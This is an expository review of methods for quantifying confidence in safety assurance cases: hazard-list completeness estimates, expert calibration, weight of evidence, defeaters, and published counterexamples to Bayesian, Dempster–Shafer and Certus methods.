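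A sensitivity analysis can also show ignorance about a claim such as the bound on H2. The assessor repeats the calculation with every prior that a reasonable person might hold and reports the range of results. Suppose these priors run from 10 to 90 per cent. If a clean test is four times as likely when the bound holds as when it fails, confidence after the test runs from 31 to 97 per cent. If the evidence is a thousand times as likely, the range is 99.1 to 99.99 per cent. A wide range shows ignorance much as a gap between belief and plausibility does, and every figure in it follows the ordinary rules of probability. The worst-case priors used for test results are a version of this analysis that reports only the lower end of the range.

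The method cannot start from complete ignorance, though. If the priors run from 0 to 1, the range after any finite amount of evidence still runs from 0 to 1, because a prior close enough to 0 or 1 barely moves. In subjective logic, a single observation does reduce uncertainty, from 1 to two thirds, but only because the 2 in its formulas gives the starting opinion the weight of two observations. Its users therefore have to defend the 2 and the base rate, just as a probabilist has to defend the choice of priors from 10 to 90 per cent.

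## How can a credence be given to a claim that cannot be tested?

In the worked case that came out at 81 per cent, the least certain input was the claim that the developers had found every significant hazard. No test could have produced its value of 0.9. A safety case also depends on the untestable claims that each inference rule is sound, that the operating environment will stay as the analysis assumed and, when it relies on a track record, that the new system resembles the old ones. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that sideclaims are often the main source of remaining doubt. In their method, the assessors or outside experts supply a probability for assumptions.

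### Why no trial settles these claims

A trial can refute the claim that a hazard list is complete by revealing a hazard that nobody listed, but a trial without surprises confirms very little, because a rare hazard may need decades or an unusual combination of events to appear. Indirect evidence comes from comparing lists made by different teams and from checking old lists against later accidents.

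To test an inference rule such as "software that passes these tests meets its limit", someone would have to collect many programs that passed and measure how often each one failed. With a strict limit, each measurement takes millions of hours. If an assessor cannot prove the rule by logic, they can look at how similar arguments have fared and search for cases where the premises hold but the conclusion doesn't.

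Trials take place in today's conditions, but a claim about the operating environment covers the years ahead. An assessor can ask how often comparable environments have changed and whether anyone would notice a change in time. Another option is to narrow the claim. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) gives the example of a system that sometimes fails in the cold. The claim that it works reliably above freezing can still be supported, but the assessor then has to consider whether the operators will leave it switched off in winter.

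A one-off system provides no sample. The only evidence from experience is the record of other systems, and somebody has to decide which of them are similar enough to count.

### How complete is a hazard list?

Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and say that the standard methods do not guarantee completeness. Two contractors competing for the same British defence equipment contract each drew up a hazard list from the same user requirements. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, compared the lists to estimate how much one team misses, using a method that biologists use to count animals.

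A biologist catches and tags some animals, releases them, and later catches a second batch. If half of the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of the population. For hazards, the first team's list plays the part of the tagged animals:

estimated total = (hazards on list 1 × hazards on list 2) / hazards on both

| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both lists | Found by at least one | Estimated total |
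|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the project phase | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End of the phase | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

By the end, each contractor had found about 85 per cent of the estimated total. Each had missed hazards that the other found, including excessive vibration in one case and inadequate ventilation in the other, although both employed experienced safety engineers and spent almost the same number of hours on the work. Different designs explain some of the differences between the lists, and some of the missing hazards may have been minor. Even so, 90 per cent confidence that a single team's list is complete looks hard to defend on this evidence.

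The two lists together do better. An estimated 0.9 hazards remain unfound, and if the number missing follows a Poisson distribution with that mean, the chance that none are missing is about 42 per cent.

That figure depends on the teams working independently and on every hazard being equally easy to find. Caseley and colleagues warn that easy hazards bias the result. Suppose 35 hazards are so obvious that every team lists them, and each team has a 20 per cent chance of finding any of 28 others. Two teams would then typically list about 41 hazards each, with 36 in common, which is close to the contractors' results. The formula would estimate a total of about 46 hazards when there are 63, and about 18 would be on neither list. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence when it suggests that hazards are missing than when it suggests that the list is complete.

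Comparing lists with later accidents avoids this problem but takes much longer. Caseley and colleagues cite experiments by Suokas in which HAZOP, a method where a team works through a design looking for deviations, identified 71 per cent of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. This check still misses any hazard that never caused an accident during the system's life.

### Structured expert judgement

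When records are this sparse, people have to estimate the number. One of the few practitioners who spoke positively about quantitative methods in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) said that experts find it easier to correct a starting figure than to produce one. But a starting figure can also bias their estimates towards it, so researchers have developed more careful procedures.

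Roger Cooke's "classical model", which dates from the late 1980s, is a procedure for testing experts before using their opinions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviews its results. The procedure has four steps.

1. Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of calibration questions, which come from the same field but have answers that the analyst knows or will soon know. One such question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. For each quantity the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5 per cent chance that the truth lies below the low one and a 5 per cent chance that it lies above the high one.
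2. The analyst calculates the expert's statistical accuracy, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
3. The analyst also measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, since anyone can be accurate by giving enormous ones.
4. The two scores multiplied together give the expert's weight, and an expert whose accuracy is below a cut-off gets a weight of zero. The pooled answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

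With ten calibration questions, about one true value should fall outside the expert's ranges. Suppose five do, three below and two above, and the other five split two and three around the middle values. The accuracy score is then about 0.014, so the expert would fail a test at the usual 5 per cent level.

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that the ranges people give with 90 per cent confidence usually contain the truth about half the time. In their first experiment, experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth than novices' ranges but were also narrower, so they missed just as often.

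The result also depends on the rule for pooling the experts' estimates. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probability distributions keeps both possibilities. For the ground beef question, the average of 48 experts' middle values was 533, while the middle value of the pooled distribution was close to the true answer of 200.

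For a claim that is either true or false, pooling reduces to a weighted average of probabilities. If three assessors give 95, 80 and 50 per cent for the completeness of a hazard list, equal weights give 75 per cent. If weights based on their calibration scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the result is 60.5 per cent. A good way to test calibration here would be to show the assessors hazard lists from old projects and ask how many further hazards came to light in the first ten years of service.

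The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, relies on discussion instead of test scores. Experts answer separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends them a summary of the answers and reasons, they revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the group. But agreement at the end is weak evidence of accuracy, since people also move towards the majority when the majority is wrong.

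### How well do experts' probabilities match outcomes?

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions. About three quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the 5 per cent level. The organisers had chosen these experts for their knowledge of their fields, so a person can know a subject well without knowing how uncertain to be about it.

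Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies when the analysts tested the weights on questions they had not used to set them. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weighting did slightly better on statistical accuracy alone, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. A safety assessor who mainly fears overconfidence might reasonably choose equal weights. Performance weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received some weight on at least one subset of the calibration questions, and for seven of those eight, the weight ranged from none to all of it depending on the subset.

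Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were only luck by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If they were, the real panel's average accuracy should have been in the top 5 per cent of shuffled results in two or three studies, but it was in 20. Their figures also show that averaging the experts' middle values typically gives a single best estimate with 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted method. The performance-weighted method therefore reduces the error by about 39 per cent, not the 65 per cent they report.

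Quick judgements about true-or-false statements are worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) covers more than 60,000 probability estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials, mostly about current affairs. Statements that the officials considered 90 per cent likely were true 58 per cent of the time. Among the numerical answers, statements they considered 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time, so they were more overconfident about statements they thought likely to be true than about those they thought likely to be false. Two minutes of training significantly improved their estimates.

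These were survey answers, whereas people reviewing a safety case have more time and better information. The same article mentions a study of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made as part of their work, and these were underconfident. Overconfidence is therefore common but not inevitable, and an assessor's own record is a better guide than a general correction for it.

Such a record is hard to build at the levels of confidence that safety cases need. An assessor who says "99.9 per cent" but is right only 99 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making 300 such judgements in a row without an error, so it takes roughly that many to detect the difference. Few people make 300 comparable safety judgements in a career, and for claims like completeness they rarely learn whether they were right. The worst-case bound for a protection system required 99.91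 per cent confidence, and no evidence from calibration studies supports accepting such a figure as stated.

Long-range claims are even harder to check. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, answered questions about threats to humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for reasons that helped others improve theirs. After 38 questions had been resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Calibration questions are supposed to show whose estimates to trust, but good scores on these short-range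 questions could not do that for long-range estimates.

The tournament is also relevant to the claim that an environment will stay the same. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events. Yet on four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and the subject experts 24.6 per cent. Predicting no change is a good default that sometimes fails badly, and the forecasters did not reliably know when it would fail. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts, which requires several people but no discussion between them, improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

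### Which past systems count?

Experts and analysts often start from the outcomes of similar cases. The set of cases is called a reference class, and any system belongs to many reference classes.

A hypothetical company has built 20 door controllers, of which 19 met their safety targets. Its new controller is the first to use a wireless sensor. Across the railway industry, six earlier systems were the first of their kind to use such sensors, and two of them met their targets. An assessor with no other opinion can use the rule (successes + 1)/(cases + 2), which generalizes the rule for an unbroken record of success. The company's record gives 20/22, or 91 per cent, and the record of first uses gives 3/8, or 37.5 per cent.

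Both classes are reasonable. Systems in the first share the new system's developer and product, and those in the second share the feature most likely to cause trouble. The class that matches best, wireless door controllers from this company, is empty. Narrowing a class makes its members more similar to the new system but leaves fewer of them, and there is no formula for how narrow the class should be.

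In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1985) discusses the same problem in court cases. He notes that an accused person has a much lower initial probability of guilt as a random person in the world than as a resident of the village where the crime happened. In this case, both classes lead to the same answer if the assessor knows how often local people commit such crimes. The assessor can start from the whole world and then count living in the village as evidence, or start from the village and not count it again.

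Reconciling the classes for the door controller would require knowing how much more often wireless sensors occur in failed projects than in successful ones among companies with good records. Nobody has that figure. An assessor can report both 37.5 and 91 per cent and look for evidence that helps decide between them, such as tests of the sensor under interference. Good suggests splitting the evidence into pieces, judging them in different combinations and checking that the answers agree. This reveals inconsistency but does not supply the missing data.

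### Evidence that would have appeared anyway

Whatever the starting point, the assessor then has to decide how far each piece of evidence should move it. For a claim C and evidence E, Good measures the weight of evidence as

weight = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The ratio inside the brackets is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the final odds, as with testing and static analysis. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the weights of conditionally independent pieces of evidence add. The weight in decibans, Turing's unit, is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4, which Good thought was about the smallest change in evidence that a person can perceive.

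In the earlier example of a test for software bugs, a clean result is 99 per cent likely if the bug is absent and 13 per cent likely if it is present. The ratio is 7.6, or about 9 decibans.

Evidence that would appear in either case has a ratio close to 1 and a weight close to zero. The following invented figures concern a hazard list that an assessor thinks has an even chance of being complete:

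| Evidence | Chance if complete | Chance if incomplete | Ratio | Decibans | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author declares the list complete | 99% | 98% | 1.01 | 0.04 | 50.3% |
| A short review finds nothing to add | 100% | 90% | 1.11 | 0.5 | 52.6% |
| An independent team finds nothing to add | 100% | 20% | 5 | 7.0 | 83.3% |

All three pieces of evidence favour the claim and could be cited for it in a safety case, but only the last should change anyone's mind, because an incomplete list would probably have failed the check. How much a clean review should count depends on how often reviews of this kind find a hazard that is really missing. Experiments suggest that this rate can be low. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports a mean recall, or share of the expected results that participants found, of 44 per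 cent with the best of three techniques and 23 per cent with the worst. If a check would find a missing hazard 44 per cent of the time, finding nothing gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.56, or 2.5 decibans.

Other measures of evidence exist, and they can give different results. Barrett and colleagues mention one named after Keynes, the logarithm of P(C | E)/P(C), which compares confidence after the evidence with confidence before. Good objects to this kind of measure because it depends on the assessor's initial confidence. It gives the same score to a rise from 25 to 50 per cent as to a rise from 50 per cent to certainty, although the first only triples the odds and the second would take an infinite amount of evidence.

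*A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* raises a difficulty with Good's measure, which is that it compares only two hypotheses, the claim and its negation. The negation here, "the list is incomplete", covers many possibilities. The list might lack one obscure hazard or a dozen obvious ones, and a clean review is much more likely in the first case. Suppose the assessor considers these two cases equally likely if the list is incomplete, and a review would detect the problem 20 per cent of the time in the first and 99 per cent in the second. The chance of a clean review is then (0.8 + 0.01)/2, or 40.5 per cent, and the weight is 3.9 decibans. After a clean review, almost all the remaining doubt concerns the obscure hazard, so a second review of the same kind, even by new people, adds only 1.0 deciban. To reduce the doubt further, the company needs a method that is good at finding obscure hazards.

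The support that evidence gives a claim can be measured by a ratio: the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Turing proved that for a false claim this ratio averages 1 over all the evidence that might turn up, so a false claim has at most a 1 per cent chance of getting a ratio of 100 or more. This is reassuring only if the assessor has both probabilities right, and for an untestable claim they are matters of judgement. Good thinks people can often judge the ratio more easily than either probability alone, since both may be tiny.

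### Counting eliminated doubts

Goodenough and colleagues propose to do without these probabilities. They start from an idea of Francis Bacon's, that confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons to doubt it and show that those reasons do not apply. They call such a reason a defeater, and they distinguish three kinds:

- **Rebutting defeaters** would make the claim false.
- **Undermining defeaters** would make the evidence false or unreliable.
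- **Undercutting defeaters** would break the inference, so that the claim might be false even though the evidence is good.

If an author has identified n defeaters and eliminated i of them, confidence is "i out of n", written i/n. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen called this a Baconian probability. It is a count, not a fraction, so reducing 4/8 to 1/2 would wrongly suggest that only one defeater remains instead of four. A score of 0/8 means that nobody has yet eliminated any of the eight defeaters, but the claim may still be true.

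Their example is a program with four blocks of code and the claim that no block contains an error that makes it fail every time it runs. A single test runs three of the blocks successfully.

| Kind of defeater | Defeaters | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A gross error in block 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 3/4 |
| Undercutting | Running every block successfully might not rule out gross errors | 1/1 |
| Undermining | The pass verdict is wrong; the results are for another version; the record of which blocks ran is wrong | 0/3 |
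| **All** | | **4/8** |

The undercutting defeater is eliminated because the inference follows from the definition of a gross error. The undermining defeaters remain because nobody has checked them. The table shows that the author's next steps are to run the fourth block and audit the test equipment.

Goodenough and colleagues think the count of eliminated defeaters captures progress better than a probability does. If each of four blocks has a one in a thousand chance of a gross error, confidence that there is none starts at 99.6 per cent and the test raises it only to 99.9 per cent, while the count of eliminated rebutting defeaters rises from 0/4 to 3/4. But the difference comes from how they present the probability. The test cuts doubt by three quarters, from 0.4 to 0.1 per cent, and the weight of evidence is a respectable 6 decibans.

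Of the 19 practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 12 had worked with defeaters, but only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system. One interviewee described a company that had been writing safety cases for each release. When it first tried looking for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had never noticed, around 12 of them hard to fix. This supports the search for defeaters, though it doesn't show that counting them measures confidence.

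### Unequal and unknown doubts

The count treats all defeaters alike, and Goodenough and colleagues admit that some are more likely than others. In the four-block program, suppose that three blocks are simple, with a 0.1 per cent chance each of a gross error, and the fourth is complicated, with a 10 per cent chance. Confidence in the program is 89.7 per cent before any test. The choice of test then has these effects, leaving aside doubts about the test itself:

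| Blocks run successfully | Rebutting defeaters eliminated | Confidence that there is no gross error |
|---|---|---|
| The three simple ones | 3/4 | 90.0% |
| Only the complicated one | 1/4 | 99.7% |

The higher count is paired with the much lower confidence. Weighting each defeater by its likelihood would correct this, but it would bring back the probabilities that counting was meant to avoid.

The count also depends on how the author divides up the argument. The program has two possible paths through its four blocks, and the test covers one of them. An author who lists one defeater per path gets 1/2, while listing one per block gives 3/4 on the same evidence. Goodenough and colleagues conclude that nobody should compare counts from different arguments. The count also does not reflect how thoroughly the evidence has eliminated a doubt. If 15,000 successful tests are enough to eliminate a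 defeater, 30,000 do not raise the count further.

Defeaters that nobody has thought of are a more serious problem, because n includes only those on the list. A careless author who lists two defeaters and resolves both gets 2/2, which Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence, while a careful author who lists 20 and resolves 18 gets only 18/20. Practitioners told Diemert and colleagues that they had no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters, and that rewording ordinary claims as defeaters can inflate the apparent confidence.

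A search that turns up 25 new doubts also suggests that the earlier reviews were poor and that more doubts may remain, even after the company has resolved all 25. The method for counting hazards could estimate how many. If one team lists 20 doubts and another lists 15, with ten in common, they have found 25 between them out of an estimated 30. Resolving every one gives a score of 25/25 but leaves about five doubts unlisted, or more if both teams tend to think of the same things. How much those five matter depends on how likely each is to be true. Since nobody has described them, an assessor's only guide is how serious unlisted doubts have proved to be in earlier safety cases.

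## Do the calculations give answers that a decision can rest on?

An assessor who has put a number on every claim, including those that rest on judgement, can calculate a figure for the top claim. That figure helps someone decide whether to approve the system only if it would have been clearly lower for an unsafe system. For most of the methods in the 2016 NASA review, Graydon and Holloway found cases where an unsafe system would not have received a clearly lower figure.

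### Breaking the published examples

Graydon and Holloway took twelve methods from fifteen papers and tried to reproduce each worked example. They then altered the examples and looked for implausible results, keeping the original weights and settings so that they couldn't be accused of misapplying the methods. They found an implausible result for nine of the twelve. Of the other three, two had no example they could replicate, and one had an example that was unsuitable for altering.

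Six methods let good evidence about some claims hide bad evidence about others. One of the six is the Dempster–Shafer method of Ayoub and colleagues, who wrote the example with H1 and H2. Graydon and Holloway stretched that example to 21 hazards, of which the designers claim to have eliminated 20 and made the last one rare enough. The method rates the evidence for each claim as partly sufficient, partly insufficient and partly uncertain, and gives these results for the conclusion:

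| Evidence | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| One of the 20 proofs is almost worthless | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Operating history contradicts the bound on the last hazard | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

Sufficiency stays far above uncertainty in every row, so all three arguments are acceptable by the method's test. This is because the method gives every hazard equal weight in the average, so no single hazard can move it by more than 1/21. In the last row, the sufficiency of the evidence for the contradicted bound falls from 0.81 to 0.33, but the sufficiency of the conclusion falls by only about 0.02.

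A method by Zeng, Lu and Zhong is even less sensitive. When an assessor has very high confidence in three of four safety requirements and very low confidence in the fourth, the method still assigns 97.3 per cent of belief to "very high confidence" that the system is safe. The figure is 98.8 per cent when there is good evidence for all four.

Graydon and Holloway do not consider this a fatal flaw as long as engineers investigate every bad result anyway. They worry that someone will use the reassuring total as a reason not to investigate.

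### Dividing one hazard into many

Analysts can split one hazard into two, or merge two into one, without changing the system or the evidence. Confidence in safety should stay about the same when they do this, but with three of the methods it does not.

Graydon and Holloway tested the method of Ayoub and colleagues by keeping the worthless proof but merging 19 of the other hazards into one, which left three. Sufficiency fell from 0.765 to 0.079, and the argument became unacceptable. Most of this drop seems to come from a slip in the calculation. The published figures exactly match a calculation in which each of the three hazards keeps its old weight of 1/21 and the rest of the weight counts as uncertainty. With a weight of one third each, sufficiency would be 0.55 and uncertainty 0.07, so the argument would still be acceptable.

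A fall from 0.765 to 0.55 is still large for a change of labels. The same thing happens in a method by Yamamoto, which rates claims from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied). Merging nine well-controlled hazards into one lowers the top claim's rating from 1.85 to 1.25, because the one badly controlled hazard then makes up more of the average.

### A hazard list that nobody trusts

Another case concerns a Bayesian network that Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng published in 2012. It combines 90 per cent confidence that the designers have eliminated two listed hazards with some confidence that the list is complete. Graydon and Holloway varied only the second figure:

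| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% (original) | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

Someone who is almost certain that the list leaves out hazards should not be 86 per cent confident that the system is safe. (Bloomfield and Rushby quote the lowest input as 0.01 per cent, but that would give 86.400.)

The cause is a single table of probabilities inside the network. If the list is incomplete but the missing information was obtainable, the table still gives an 80 per cent chance that the premises are adequate. If nobody could have obtained the information, it treats the premises as certainly adequate. Let c be confidence in completeness and a the chance that the information was obtainable. Then

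confidence in safety = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × a × (1 − c))

This cannot fall below 72 per cent, whatever anyone thinks of the list. The NASA report prints 85 per cent for a, but its three results follow only if a is 20 per cent. With 85 per cent, the lowest result would be 74.7 per cent, still far too high. The network's designers called their table "very arbitrary". The table illustrates why Nešić and colleagues refused to estimate how likely a conclusion is when one of its premises is false.

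A network pattern in the SERENE manual estimates how often failures happen separately from how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway describe two systems with the same failure frequencies and the same severities, paired differently. The most severe failure is among the rarest in one system and is the most common in the other. The pattern gives identical results for both systems, although their expected harm differs by a factor of about a million.

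A third method scores a hazard log with a questionnaire on whether a second person checked the log and whether there is information on the staff's competence. A log written by one engineer and checked by another could get the top score even if both have a long record of incompetence, because that record counts as information on their competence.

### A model designed to pass these tests

Nešić and colleagues built their model partly in response to these failures and tested it on four of the cases. They started with the two-hazard fragment, where the lower limit on belief in the top claim was 0.81, and added 18 more hazards like H1.

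| Test | Lower limit on belief |
|---|---|
| 20 hazards, good evidence for all | 0.56 |
| 20 hazards, counter-evidence about H2 | 0.057 |
| 20 hazards, evidence missing for one | 0.057 |
| 2 hazards, evidence missing for H1 | 0.08 |
| 20 hazards, little trust in the hazard review | 0.063 |
| 20 hazards, 13 of the added ones at 0.99 and one at 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 20 hazards, 13 of the added ones at 0.9 and one at 0.99 | 0.19 |

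(In the last two rows, the remaining four added hazards have perfect evidence.)

Bad evidence now has a drastic effect because the factors are multiplied. Counter-evidence or missing evidence changes one factor from 1 to 0.1, and distrust of the review changes another from 0.9 to 0.1.

The 0.56 is harder to reproduce. According to the paper, each added hazard has the same values as H1. If H1's value is 0.95, as the order of the paper's list suggests, the result should be no higher than 0.32. If it is 0.99 and all the proofs rely on one verification tool, the result should be 0.68. A result of 0.56 fits a value of about 0.98 per added hazard, which is 0.99 for the proof multiplied by 0.99 for a separate tool. The last two rows do not quite fit either arrangement. They should be 0.64 and 0.20 with a shared tool, or 0.54 and 0.17 with separate tools.

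The model's pass on the hazard-splitting test is also less convincing than it looks. Nešić and colleagues compare the two cases with missing evidence, 0.08 and 0.057, and are satisfied that both are low. With all the evidence in place, however, going from two hazards to 20 lowers belief from 0.81 to 0.56. They defend this fall by arguing that more imperfectly controlled hazards mean more doubt. That is right if the 18 extra hazards are new, but not if an analyst has split H1 into 19 parts covered by the same proof. To keep the overall belief unchanged, the analyst would have to raise confidence in each part to about 99.95 per cent, or recognize that the proof holds or fails for all the parts at once. The person who enters the numbers has to distinguish new hazards from split ones, because the model does not.

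### Rejecting bad arguments before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby answer most of the counterexamples by pointing to the logical check that comes before their calculation, in which an assessor must judge every claim to be true. A claim would fail this check if its proof were worthless or if operating history contradicted it, and the assessor would send the case back for correction.

They do not need this defence for the hazard list, where their calculation gives sensible answers. They treat the list's completeness as a sideclaim and multiply by the confidence in it, so 90 per cent confidence in the two eliminations becomes 89.9 per cent with a trusted list, 76.5 per cent with the original one and about 0.09 per cent with the distrusted one.

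Bloomfield and Rushby do need this defence when there are many hazards, because their average hides a weak claim just as the older methods do. The defence therefore depends on how confident an assessor must be to judge a claim true, and they give no figure for this. Barrett and colleagues, who applied an earlier version of the method, also found that it lacked thresholds and concluded that practitioners must propose their own, based on the system and the risks of deploying it.

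Bloomfield and Rushby's examples include claims with 80 per cent confidence, so their cut-off cannot be higher than that. Suppose 19 claims have 95 per cent confidence and one has 80. All pass, and the average is 94.3 per cent, although the chance that every claim is true is at most 80 per cent. If the cut-off were 50 per cent, the weakest claim could be at 51 and the average would still be 92.8. Rejecting unsound arguments removes the absurd cases but leaves the moderately bad ones, which are harder to spot by eye. Bloomfield and Rushby say the calculation should expose such claims, and they suggest the product and the sum of doubts as extra warning signals. Both would work here because they change sharply when one claim is weak.

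If two claims have 95 and 50 per cent confidence, their average is 72.5 per cent. Replacing the first with ten smaller claims at 95 per cent raises the average to 90.9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby dismiss this hazard-splitting problem as contrived, because an argument usually divides in a natural way and ten small test campaigns would each justify less confidence than one large one. A simpler repair is to divide the first claim's weight among the ten smaller claims, which keeps the average at 72.5 per cent. The weights in such an average stand for the probabilities of separate circumstances, so splitting a circumstance should also split its weight.

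### Does stated confidence match what happens?

Nešić and colleagues conclude that their results strongly indicate that the calculation is sound, and that an assessor can trust the answer if the inputs are reliable. But the tests check only whether belief moves in the right direction and by a noticeable amount. Squaring every result would turn 0.81 into 0.66 and preserve all the required orderings, so the tests cannot show that 0.81 is the right number. The designers also knew the counterexamples in advance, so handling them correctly is weaker evidence than passing a test they had not seen.

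There was little evidence for the older methods either. Graydon and Holloway found one experiment and one survey. In the experiment, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge steps in arguments. The students' answers differed from the method's by 0.66 to 1.10 categories on a five-point scale, depending on the type of argument, which is about as much as they differed from the students' own earlier answers. This agreement is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same data to set the method's parameters, and the students and the formula could both be wrong. In the survey, 21 safety experts saw a presentation about another method rather than a record of its results. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and eight were neutral. Ten years after the NASA review, Herd and colleagues still illustrated their subjective-logic method with one simple worked example.

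Graydon and Holloway propose three better tests:

- Different people who apply a method to the same argument should get similar results.
- Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also give similar results.
- Systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents.

A method that always reports "medium" would pass the first test, so repeatability alone proves little. Even passing the third test shows only that the method ranks systems correctly. To take a score of 90 per cent literally, we would want about nine in ten of the systems with that score to turn out acceptably safe.

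That would take many systems. If 16 out of 20 such systems met their targets, the true rate might be 80 per cent, but a true rate of 90 per cent would also produce 16 or fewer successes 13 per cent of the time. Someone would also have to establish whether each system met its target, which for a strict hazard bound takes millions of hours of operation. If a method gives only a lower limit, the results could show that the limit was too high but not that it was too low, because a success rate above the limit is consistent with it. Safety cases are generally confidential, and accidents are rare. No published study has collected such a record for any of these methods.

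### What practitioners make of the numbers

Engineers who write safety cases mostly don't use these calculations. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners. All had relied on some form of review, and 13 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods. One said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who are used to trusting numbers in engineering might trust this one. Another imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86 per cent confident nobody would be harmed, and then having to prove that figure. A third asked whom to believe when two assessors enter totally different values.

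These opinions come mostly from people who have never used the methods. Eleven of the 13 critics knew of them but had not applied them to a real system. Only two respondents had, one a supporter and the other someone whose opinion was unclear. The researchers also recruited through their own professional contacts, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. But the critics had a lot of relevant experience (the group averaged 16 years in assurance), and their objections match what Graydon and Holloway found by calculation.

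Sixteen of the interviewees thought that assessing confidence should be mandatory or at least recommended, and 17 said that doing so, usually by review, had helped their projects. Fourteen had used the results to communicate with managers, customers or other stakeholders, but only six had used them to support a decision to deploy. The most common obstacles were extra work (mentioned by 13) and poor guidance (12). Ten said that the results of quantitative methods are hard to interpret.

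### Words instead of numbers

*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) is an attempt to meet these objections. Diemert and Weber point out that nobody can say why a confidence of 0.93 should be acceptable and 0.92 not, and that non-experts may misread 0.93 confidence as meaning a 7 per cent chance of system failure. Their method lets an assessor write "high" or "very low" instead of a number. Each term stands for a fuzzy set, a range that can include some values only partly. "High", for instance, might fully include confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 and partly include values down to 0.5 and up to 0.9.

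The assessor also writes the rule for each step of the argument, in a small programming language that colleagues can read. For example, a claim might be rated low if either piece of evidence is low, and high otherwise. There are also ready-made rules, including FUSE, which converts the words to scores from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", averages them and rounds down. A medium and a very low rating, scored 3 and 1, combine to "low". Defeaters have negative scores.

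Readable rules make mistakes easier to find but do not prevent them. If 19 hazards have "certain" evidence and one has "zero", the FUSE average is 5.7 and the conclusion is "very high", which is the masking problem again. A rule that takes the minimum would return "zero", but the user has to know to choose it.

Expressing confidence in words doesn't settle how much is enough either. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, which contributed to the failure. They also cite the *Challenger* disaster, where managers relied on risk figures that were far too precise while engineers expressed serious doubts in words.

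### How much work the methods take

Graydon and Holloway doubted that some methods could be used on a full-sized argument. One method needs nine probabilities for every step of reasoning. Another adds at least 51 diagram elements for every item of evidence, or more than 6,700 for an argument with 132 items.

In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated the effort three methods require by counting the decisions a user must make in a tree-shaped argument of about 350 nodes, close to the average size of six published assurance cases. For their typical scenario, they assumed that one step in five needs individual attention and that software fills in default values for the rest.

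| Method | Decisions, typical | Hours, typical | Decisions, worst case | Hours, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 10,141 | 270 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 971 | 18 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 26 | 1,716 | 34 |

The worst case for Certus is so high because a user could in principle write a separate rule for every combination of its nine levels of belief.

Diemert and Weber acknowledge that their time estimates are based on intuition. They allow five minutes for each rating of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a step. Rating the evidence takes 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. The Dempster–Shafer method takes twice as long as Certus, mainly because it requires two ratings of each item and they allow five minutes for each. If the second rating took a few seconds, most of the gap would disappear. The one-hour difference between Certus and the Bayesian network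 is too small to mean anything. Diemert and Weber also designed Certus, and Diemert works for a company that sells software for managing safety cases.

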